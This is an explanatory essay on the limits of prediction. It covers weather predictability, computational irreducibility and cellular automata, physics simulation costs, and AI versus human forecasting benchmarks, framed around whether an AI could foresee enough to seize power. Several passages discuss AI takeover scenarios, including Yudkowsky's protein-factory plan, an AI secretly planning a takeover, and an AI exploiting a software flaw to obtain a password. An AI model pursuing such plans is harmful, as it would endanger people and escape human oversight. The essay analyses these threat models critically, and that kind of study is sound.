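Researchers usually estimate the ultimate limit of weather forecasting by giving a physics-based model a nearly perfect starting state and seeing how much longer its forecasts stay accurate. Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics now reach about ten days. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that cutting the error in the starting state to a tenth of its present size would extend this to about 15 days (cited in Vonich and Hakim, 2025, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*). At a gain of one day per decade, those five days would take half a century. In other simulations, the limit was 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

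*The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* went further and reduced the starting error in steps to a thousandth of its present size. This added four to five days of predictability, nearly all of it from the first tenfold reduction. Under the logarithmic law alone, each further tenfold reduction would have added about as much as the first. The result therefore supports Lorenz's later argument that better measurement cannot extend forecasts beyond a certain limit, assuming that the model represents the growth of small errors correctly.

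That assumption is hard to check with learned models. Selz and Craig (2023) gave Pangu-Weather starting states that differed by tiny amounts and found that the differences grew much more slowly than in a physics-based model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same in other learned models. The learned models are chaotic, but small errors in them grow at the same rate as larger ones, whereas in a physics-based model the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Someone who relied on a learned model would therefore conclude that ever more precise measurements would keep extending the forecast.

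Researchers disagree about whether to correct this. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tested four newer models, concludes that future models need better physical constraints. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that a model with realistic error growth would forecast less accurately.

### Skill at thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit by asking whether any starting state would have let GraphCast, another learned model, produce a good forecast a month ahead. They began with the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state on a given day in 2020, ran the forecast and compared it with what had happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all of them slightly and ran the forecast again. After hundreds of repetitions, first with two-day forecasts and then with gradually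 longer ones, they had a starting state tuned to that stretch of weather.

Tuning reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86 per cent across 732 starting times, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. Forecasts in a smaller set tuned over 32 days stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill until day 33.

Nobody can use this method to forecast, because it requires knowing the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict. A forecaster working in real time can tune the starting state only to past measurements, which data assimilation already does. Vonich and Hakim found that the adjustments were partly alike from day to day, mainly in strengthening the tropical circulation. But applying the average adjustment to every forecast reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Almost all of the improvement came from corrections specific to each date.

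They argue that the result still shows the atmosphere to be predictable for at least a month at large scales, since otherwise no starting state would have worked. This does not quite follow, because small changes to a chaotic model's starting state can greatly alter its forecast, so adjustments made with hindsight can greatly improve the fit. Under Lorenz's doubling rule, for example, any record of thirty coin tosses has a starting number whose successive values are above one half exactly when the coin came up heads, but finding that number does not make coin tosses predictable.

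Tuning GraphCast is much harder than this, because the starting state contains only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the month of weather it has to reproduce. The success is evidence that the model's rules resemble the atmosphere's. But some of the tuning evidently compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Their work is a good reason to doubt that the two-week limit is settled, but it does not yet establish a different one.

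### Forecasts of averages

Forecasters have made more practical progress beyond two weeks by predicting larger-scale conditions, which can be forecast further ahead. Bauer and colleagues put the limit of predictability at hours to days for small-scale events, about a month for large-scale weather patterns and about a season for anomalies in the global circulation. Sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific are predictable three to four months ahead.

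Two to six weeks ahead, a forecast has lost most of the information in its starting state, and the slow influence of the oceans is still weak. A team that included researchers at MIT trained a model to correct the systematic errors of existing forecasts in this range. Winn (2026) reports in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* that the model doubled the accuracy of a leading model and was the first to beat historical averages throughout the range. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Snell (2026) describes an experimental learned model from ECMWF that matches the centre's physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth. Winn's statement that learned models on their own do worse than physics-based ones this far ahead is therefore already out of date.

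These forecasts are of modest use. On 29 November 2026, the new ECMWF model forecast that Christmas week would be about 1 °C warmer than normal across most of Europe. An energy company could use that to decide how much gas to buy, but it would not help someone who needed to know whether it would snow in Paris on Christmas Day.

### What carries over to human affairs

The weather record gives some support to both sides of the dispute about AI. Critics can point out that after seventy years of work and an enormous growth in computing, daily weather can be forecast only about ten days ahead, and perhaps five more days can be gained. Defenders can reply that a better method recently brought as much improvement in one step as used to take a decade, even though forecasters were already very good. An AI could have a real advantage over its rivals without being able to see much further ahead than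 they can.

But weather is an unusually favourable case. Physicists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, while nobody knows such equations for a government or an army. Learned models can forecast the weather without being given the equations, but they need many examples. Forty years of weather at six-hour intervals provides about 58,000 snapshots of the whole globe, whereas history offers far fewer wars and coups, each in different circumstances. An AI takeover would also be unprecedented, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that learned models are weakest on extremes that have no precedent in their training data.

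Weather forecasters can also measure what they need to know. Satellites observe temperature and moisture almost everywhere, but no comparable instrument records what a general intends to do or how loyal the troops are. An AI with access to enough private messages could learn some of this, though it would still miss whatever people had not written down or not yet decided.

The difference in feedback may be just as important. A forecasting centre that issues two forecasts a day learns from more than 700 results a year. A planner that carries out two-year plans one after another sees only five results in a decade, and has trouble telling skill from luck. Finally, a hurricane follows the same path whether or not anyone has published a forecast of its track, whereas people who discover a plan against them can change what they do.

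## What is computational irreducibility, and which shortcuts survive it?

A process is computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much work as running every step. Such a process is hard to predict even for someone who knows its rules and starting state perfectly. Weather forecasters, by contrast, know the equations but cannot measure the starting state exactly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram popularized computational irreducibility in *A New Kind of Science* (2002).

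A system can be chaotic without being irreducible. Lorenz's doubling rule, for example, is chaotic but has a shortcut. Someone who knows the starting number exactly can find the thousandth value by multiplying that number by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and folding the result back into the range from 0 to 1, without working out the 999 values in between.

A planner can still predict an irreducible process by simulating it on a faster machine. If every step takes the same amount of computation, a machine ten times as fast can look ten times as many steps ahead, a much larger gain than the logarithmic one that chaos allows. Irreducibility matters most when the real process runs faster than any computer can simulate it, as with the electrons in a crystal.

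### Rule 30 and Rule 90

Wolfram studied very simple programs called elementary cellular automata. Each starts with a row of black and white cells and produces new rows one at a time. The colour of each new cell depends only on the three nearest cells in the row above. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

In Rule 30, each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the cell above or its right-hand neighbour is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour to the left-hand neighbour. If both are white, it takes the same colour as the left-hand neighbour. Starting from one black cell (#), the first steps are:

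```
start    . . . . # . . . .
step 1   . . . # # # . . .
step 2   . . # # . . # . .
step 3   . # # . # # # # .
step 4   # # . . # . . . #
```

The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, and continues to look like a series of coin tosses. The obvious way to find the colour of its cell after a million steps is to work out every earlier cell that could affect it, which takes about 500 billion small calculations. Nobody knows a dramatically better method.

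Under Rule 90, a new cell is black if the left and right neighbours of the cell above it have different colours. A random starting row produces a pattern that also looks random. But Rule 90 has a simple algebraic structure, and after a million steps the colour of any cell depends on only 128 cells of the starting row: the cell is black if an odd number of those 128 were black. Simple arithmetic shows which 128 they are, so a forecaster can skip all the rows in between. A process can therefore look very complicated and still have a shortcut that an observer has not noticed.

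### Why no shortcut works for everything

The firmest result is Matthew Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any calculation a computer can.

Universality rules out a general shortcut. Suppose a forecasting program needed only a thousand steps to find what any program would output after a million. Another program could then run the forecaster on its own code and output the opposite of the forecast. The forecast would be wrong, so no such forecaster can exist. Rule 110 can run any program, so a drastic shortcut that worked for all its starting rows would be such a forecaster, after allowing for the time needed to translate programs into rows of cells.

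A related proof shows that no method can determine, for every starting row, whether a chosen pattern will ever appear. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They find Wolfram's definition somewhat loose because it is not always clear how to compare how much work different machines do.

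These proofs rule out only a method that works for every starting row, so shortcuts can still exist for particular ones. For instance, Rule 110 leaves an entirely white row white forever. Undecidability also concerns questions with no time limit, while a planner usually wants to know about the next few months or years and could in principle find out by simulating them.

Wolfram's own claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is much broader. He proposes that nearly all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple, including brains, computers and natural systems such as the weather, can do equally sophisticated computations. If so, no mind could reliably predict the world around it faster than events unfold. But the principle is a conjecture, and nobody has proved even that Rule 30 is irreducible.

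### What mathematicians know about Rule 30

*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offers prizes for answers to three questions about the middle column of the pattern that Rule 30 grows from one black cell. The questions are whether the column ever settles into a repeating pattern, whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps of work. All three were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a guide to the problem by the research project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. Wolfram's team has computed a billion cells, and they look random, but a repeating pattern could still start later. If the column does eventually repeat, anyone who finds the repeating pattern will be able to predict every later cell.

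Recent progress has been modest. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proved that if the starting row has at least one black cell but only finitely many, no column ever becomes permanently black or permanently white. The next simplest possibility, a column that alternates between the two colours forever, is still open.

On the second question, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if the starting row is random, every later cell is equally likely to be black or white. The proof does not apply to a start from one black cell. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that any machine that finds the nth cell just by reading the binary digits of n, from last to first, needs at least 8,191 internal states. This rules out some very simple shortcuts, but larger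 machines and other methods remain possible.

Even a proof that computing the nth cell takes at least n steps would not rule out a much faster method. The millionth cell, for example, might still be computable in a million steps instead of 500 billion.

### Predicting less than everything

A forecaster who does not need all the details can sometimes avoid irreducibility by coarse-graining. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this on all 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of equal length and assigned each block a single value by a fixed recipe. They looked for a new rule that predicted these values exactly. For blocks of three cells, running the original rule for three steps and then converting the row to blocks had to give the same result as converting it first and running the new rule once.

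One success was Rule 146, which looks random close up. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted a block of three cells as black only if all three were black. These blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. A black stretch therefore loses one block from each end at every step, so a stretch of 101 blocks disappears after 51 steps. A forecaster can work this out immediately, without following the individual cells.

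Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 for which they found none, and they could not tell whether more computing power would have helped. Many of the descriptions they did find were no easier to predict than the original rules.

The evidence is weakest for rules that are known to be irreducible. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule proved irreducible, and the only predictable description found for it is the trivial fact that the sequence white, black, white, black, white never appears after the starting row. Rule 146 has a more informative description, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) cites Rule 110 as a system that becomes much simpler when coarse-grained, and suggests that a predictive theory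 may just depend on finding the right level of description. Rule 110 is poor support for this, because a forecast that one small pattern will never appear is of little use.

Israeli and Goldenfeld give a better reason for optimism in their longer paper. They argue that rules for large blocks tend to be simple, and that the chance of finding an exact coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks grow. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, also accepts that every irreducible system contains infinitely many predictable features, which he calls "pockets of computational reducibility", and he links scientific and technological progress to finding them. But neither argument shows that the predictable features will be the ones a planner cares about. For example, a general may be able to predict an enemy's fuel consumption without knowing where the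 enemy will attack.

### Good answers to hard problems

Some problems are very hard only if you need the best possible answer. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map and returns to the start. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every large map, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But if distances are the same in both directions and no detour is shorter than the direct route, a fast method can always find a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, which could be good enough for a delivery company.

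Other problems are hard in the worst case but easier in the cases that matter. Predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids will fold appears to be intractable. But the proteins in living things evolved to fold reliably, and their shapes have regularities that a program can learn. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from known protein structures and greatly outperformed earlier methods, even though nobody had found an efficient way to solve the underlying physical equations.

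A planner can also choose a plan that avoids the hard calculation. Deducing someone's password from their conversation would require an impossibly detailed model of that person, but an AI that wanted the password could look for a flaw in the software instead. Engineers make similar choices. Wolfram writes that equations have been successful partly because scientists concentrated on systems where equations work, and engineers then built things out of those systems.

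### Can an AI design everything by thought alone?

In 2023 a computational physicist argued that such shortcuts would often be too inaccurate for an AI trying to invent powerful technology without experiments. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in ordinary matter, but because the electrons all affect one another, an exact solution has to cover every combination of positions they could occupy. If space is divided into K points along each of its three dimensions, N electrons have K³ᴺ possible combinations. For the 28 electrons in one sodium and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, even a crude grid with ten points along each dimension gives 10⁸⁴ combinations. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a computer would need to store a number for each combination before it could start solving the equation.

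Physicists therefore use approximations. The argument's main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which helps determine the colour of an LED and how well a solar cell absorbs light. An approximation that needs little computing often gives less than half the true band gap. Another is much more accurate but was still wrong by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

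The cost of the cheap method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the cost of the better one with the fourth power. The physicist gave rough figures for a supercomputer that takes one minute to apply the cheap method to 100 electrons:

| Electrons | Cheap method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

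By contrast, a real crystal has its band gap as soon as someone makes it, so measuring the gap may be much quicker than calculating it.

The physicist then applied this reasoning to a takeover plan described by Yudkowsky, in which an AI orders proteins from a laboratory and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds more advanced machines that eventually kill everyone at once. The physicist estimated a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one step would be impossible to work out in advance with little or no experimentation. In that case, the AI would need to run experiments, which take time, sometimes fail and might expose the plan. The physicist did not conclude that takeover was impossible, and called for similar analyses of more plausible plans.

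Critics replied that AlphaFold had already overcome a similar obstacle by learning from data. The physicist answered that success on one problem does not show that another is equally tractable. AlphaFold's accuracy was also closer to 90 per cent than to 99.9 per cent, and machine learning had not made comparable progress on band gaps. Those were the results as of 2023, and they are weak evidence about what better methods could eventually achieve. Another critic doubted that physicists would still be using the same approximations for diamond a century from now. The table shows how much computation particular methods need, and establishing a firm limit would require proving that no other method could do better.

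The argument is strong against the idea that an AI could design an entirely new kind of machine that works first time. It is weaker against AI takeover in general, because an AI could use existing technology, including any weapons or factories that people had already put under its control. The 99 per cent figure is a judgement, since nobody has calculated how hard each step of the plan would be.

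### A barrier that fell in 2026

Claims that an AI could never solve some problem efficiently often rest on expert beliefs about which problems are hard. A recent result in computer science shows how such beliefs can be wrong. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then passes through it once for each number, looking for two others that complete the sum, which takes about n² steps. Decades of research had made this method only slightly faster, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, for which the exponent was 3.

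Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses in October by reducing the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the central algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had previously tried similar approaches without success, then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

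Researchers had already proved that 3SUM takes about n² steps for a restricted class of methods, which reach an answer only by testing simple sums of the numbers. The new algorithm, which is outside that class, converts the problem into one about triangles in a network and solves that by multiplying matrices. The earlier proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to other kinds of methods. Similarly, a proof that an AI cannot achieve something in one particular way doesn't rule out its doing so in another.

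The result also quickly extended to other problems. Computer scientists had spent years proving that many problems must be hard if 3SUM or shortest paths is hard, by showing that a fast method for one of those problems would give a fast method for 3SUM or shortest paths. When Claude found a fast method for one of them, the old proofs showed how to use it to solve both 3SUM and shortest paths quickly.

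However, the practical gain is tiny. Reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 divides the number of steps by n to the power 0.0008. For a list of a billion numbers, this saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, before counting the overheads of a more complicated method. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Later improvements may be larger. In matrix multiplication, for example, the exponent has fallen from 3 to below 2.372 since the 1960s. The new methods do not speed up some other well-known problems, including the general problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. An AI can therefore overturn an expert consensus about what is impossible without gaining any useful foresight.

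### Wolfram's view of AI and his debate with Yudkowsky

In his 2023 essay, Wolfram argues that irreducibility limits what humans can know about AI as well as what AI can know about the world. People cannot write rules that guarantee an AI will never do anything bad, because the rules will have consequences that nobody can foresee. The only systematic way to avoid such surprises is to restrict the AI to behaviour that is easy to predict, which gives up much of what computers can do. An AI's inability to predict the world is therefore only partly reassuring, because humans might also predict the AI poorly.

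Wolfram finds some reassurance in his argument that there can never be a single "apex intelligence" that is best at everything, because for any achievement, some possible program would exceed it. He therefore expects many AIs to coexist, with no single winner. But the possibility of a better program doesn't mean that a rival AI actually has one. The argument also works best for tasks without an upper limit, such as running for as long as possible before stopping. It doesn't hold for tic-tac-toe, where no program can beat a perfect player. Wolfram says that one AI might still dominate in the shorter term, and he sees a danger in the present tendency to centralise AI systems.

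In November 2024 Wolfram debated AI risk with Yudkowsky for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). According to MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI could develop goals that conflict with human values and so threaten humanity's existence. Wolfram acknowledged risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky feared. According to a blogger's summary, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), Wolfram also said that he had long been used to computers being smarter than he was, and that he considered the universe smarter too.

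Several listeners found Wolfram's digressions in his discussion with Yudkowsky frustrating. In a comment on the LessWrong post *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion*, one complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility, and suspected that Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on it. The post's author recalls Wolfram saying that an AI might understand physics in a completely alien way, yet would still appear to humans to obey their physics. The author thought this made the AI's inner workings less important, because people could simply ask whether its actions would kill them.

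This reply is fair, because an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A beginner cannot predict a chess champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win. But the beginner's confidence comes from the champion's record against other players, and no AI has a comparable record of taking power from humans.

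## How well do people and AI systems forecast human affairs?

The best evidence about foresight in human affairs comes from predictions that were written down and later checked against what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the most famous such study in the 1980s, after noticing how much respected analysts disagreed about the course of the Cold War. He asked 284 people who commented on politics or economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, and collected about 28,000 forecasts over roughly twenty years.

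In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts he studied did only slightly better than assigning every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Harford calls the book a hammer blow to the reputation of forecasters everywhere in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

But other people soon did much better. From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock helped lead the winning team. Each year he and his colleagues picked the most accurate 2 per cent of their volunteers, called them superforecasters and had them work in groups. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate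 than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. This means that much of the uncertainty in ordinary forecasts was reducible, which nobody could have known from the 2005 results.

Most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year, and in Tetlock's earlier study accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both kinds of event are rare, so someone who always predicted no change would seldom have been wrong. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the forecasts reached further ahead. The prediction horizon in politics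 therefore depends on the question, just as in weather it differs between a thunderstorm and a warm season.

### Life outcomes and hit songs

Sociologists have found life outcomes hard to predict even with far more data than a political analyst usually has. For the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. They gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, the teams also saw six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. They had to predict the same outcomes for the rest.

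The best models explained about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and hardship, and only about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. (A model that predicts the average for everyone explains 0 per cent, and a perfect one explains 100 per cent.) Complicated machine-learning models barely beat a simple one that used three facts about the mother and one earlier measurement related to the outcome.

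This is strong evidence that better methods alone could get little more out of those data, but weaker evidence of an absolute limit on prediction. The teams had only about 2,000 families to learn from, far fewer examples than the learned weather models had, and a survey can miss influences such as a helpful teacher or a new friend.

Another obstacle to forecasting is that people copy one another. To study this, Salganik, Peter Dodds and the sociologist Duncan Watts (2006) invited more than 14,000 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

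The eight worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, but they produced different hits. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Studying the songs or the audience beforehand could not have identified the winner, because a few early downloads made so much difference.

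Watts and colleagues later tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread (Martin, Hofman et al., 2016, *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*). Their best model explained less than half of the variation, and most of its predictive power came from how widely the same person's earlier posts had spread.

### The prediction that AI will do no better

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human performance in some fields is already close to the irreducible error. Their first example is forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They make the testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at this, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make a similar prediction about their second example, persuading people to act against their own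 interests.

They add that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, say, 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance actually happen. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years, which found that large groups' probabilities were well calibrated overall. But a well-calibrated forecaster may still be far less accurate than is possible. In a city where it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore requires comparing the accuracy of people and AI systems.

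### ForecastBench and its critics

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the questions in each round come from data series such as share prices and interest rates. The other half come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Questions in this second half are often about one-off political events.

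The benchmark converts Brier scores to a scale on which a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 50 and one with perfect foresight scores 100. When Harford wrote, superforecasters scored 68.9 (a Brier score of about 0.10), the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and standard language models a little over 61.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. The institute cautioned that the results suggest parity more than an AI lead.

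Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. The AI systems have also answered different questions from the humans, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, also by Good Judgment, adds that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but these are facts about how the test works, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

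Another difficulty is that ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a system can score well by copying that price, which already contains the judgment of many people. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The comparison found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. This standard is slightly harsh, because the price that forecasters saw was ten days older. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating the market. On their 57 market questions with known answers, the superforecasters had a better average Brier score than the market, 0.083 against 0.100.

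The best AI system may therefore match the best human forecasters partly by starting from other people's opinions. An AI secretly planning a takeover could not start from a prediction market on whether its plan would work, because none would exist.

The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI did as well as the market, but it relied heavily on market prices and showed no ability to tell when they were wrong. Superforecasters did better. For example, they gave a 100 per cent chance to a rate cut in September 2025 that the market put in the low 90s. That example is weak evidence of greater skill, because anyone who rounds 92 per cent up to 100 will be right most of the time.

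### Metaculus's head-to-head tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human baseline. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combines their forecasts into one. It also combines the professionals' forecasts into one. A typical question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

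| Tournament | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale. A 20-point lead means roughly that the professionals gave a 61 per cent chance to what actually happened when the bots gave it 50 per cent. A 0.26-point lead would mean the professionals gave it 50.1 per cent.

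*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the summer result. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a lead at least that large, in either direction, about 93.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.935). This does not prove that they are equal, but the spring result, based on 99 questions, suggests that any difference is small. Metaculus estimated that the true gap in spring lay between a 4.9-point lead for the professionals and a 2.4-point lead for the bots.

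The parity applies only to the best bots as a team. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

This also doesn't settle how AI compares with superforecasters. Hatch, who speaks for Good Judgment, stresses in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus professionals are not Good Judgment superforecasters. Hatch invites AI companies to a contest on identical questions and says none has accepted. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was still gathering new human forecasts.

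Other recent results are mixed. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the forecasting-bot maker Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches. But they helped persuade him that language models are close to the best human forecasters, a year after he wrote that they could not compete. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 the day before the election, against 0.101 for the prediction market. This covers only 16 races, which tend to swing together, and no AI system took part.

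By December 2026, no test had shown AI clearly outperforming the best human teams on the same questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had not failed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those already falsified or soon to be. The one about forecasting may indeed be falsified soon, since the best bots closed nearly all of a 20-point gap within a year.

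### A shared ceiling or a rising line?

Parity between AI and human forecasters does not show that Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their prediction is correct. AI should catch up with people whether they are near the limit of what anyone can predict or well below it. It should then stop improving if they are near the limit, and pass them if they are well below it.

The arithmetic of the Brier score shows why this is so hard to settle. Suppose an event has a true chance p of happening and a forecaster says q. The forecaster's expected score is

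p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term remains even for a perfect forecaster, and the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. If the true chance is 0.7, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and someone who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22. An error of ten percentage points, which could matter a great deal to someone planning a coup or a merger, changes the expected score by only 0.01.

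Luck easily hides a difference that small. If the two forecasters answered 99 such questions, the worse one would score better about one time in seven. They would need to answer more than 300 independent questions before the better one's lead was likely to be statistically significant. The scores alone also don't show how large the irreducible part is.

If two forecasters have equal records but often disagree, neither has reached the ceiling on accuracy, because the average of their forecasts would score better than either. For example, if one says 60 per cent and the other 80 per cent, the Brier score of the average forecast, 70 per cent, is 0.01 better than the average of their two scores, whatever happens. In general, the gain is a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts.

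The professionals and the bots disagreed in Metaculus's spring tournament. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Averaging the two teams' forecasts would therefore have removed some error, though the spread of the results suggests a gain of less than a point. Both teams may still have been well short of the best possible score, because averaging cannot remove mistakes they share.

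*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) observes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one within months. One surprise proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that some of the uncertainty was reducible.

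In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves argues that forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling. In 2010 he, Watts and two colleagues compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models. The markets were only about 3 per cent more accurate on sports results and 6 per cent more accurate on box-office takings. Reeves thinks most questions people care about are like next month's weather, which a crude rule already predicts almost as well as possible. He expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting in the next few years.

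Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues try to make matches unpredictable, for instance by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched, while politics has no such rules. Prediction markets beat a constant forecast of 50 per cent by only 0.04 Brier points on sports questions, but professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions. A limit on forecasting accuracy estimated from sports would therefore have been far too low for politics.

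Alexander puts the chance that AI will forecast much better than top humans at about 70 per cent. He also estimates how large the gain could be, by assuming that AI improves on today's best forecasters by as much as earlier advances improved on what came before. If a prediction market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that was going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent in his three scenarios. Alexander admits that these calculations are rough, and the third rests on a loose analogy with chess. Although he expects AI to surpass top humans, he still expects the best possible forecaster to be unsure about most questions that divide people today.

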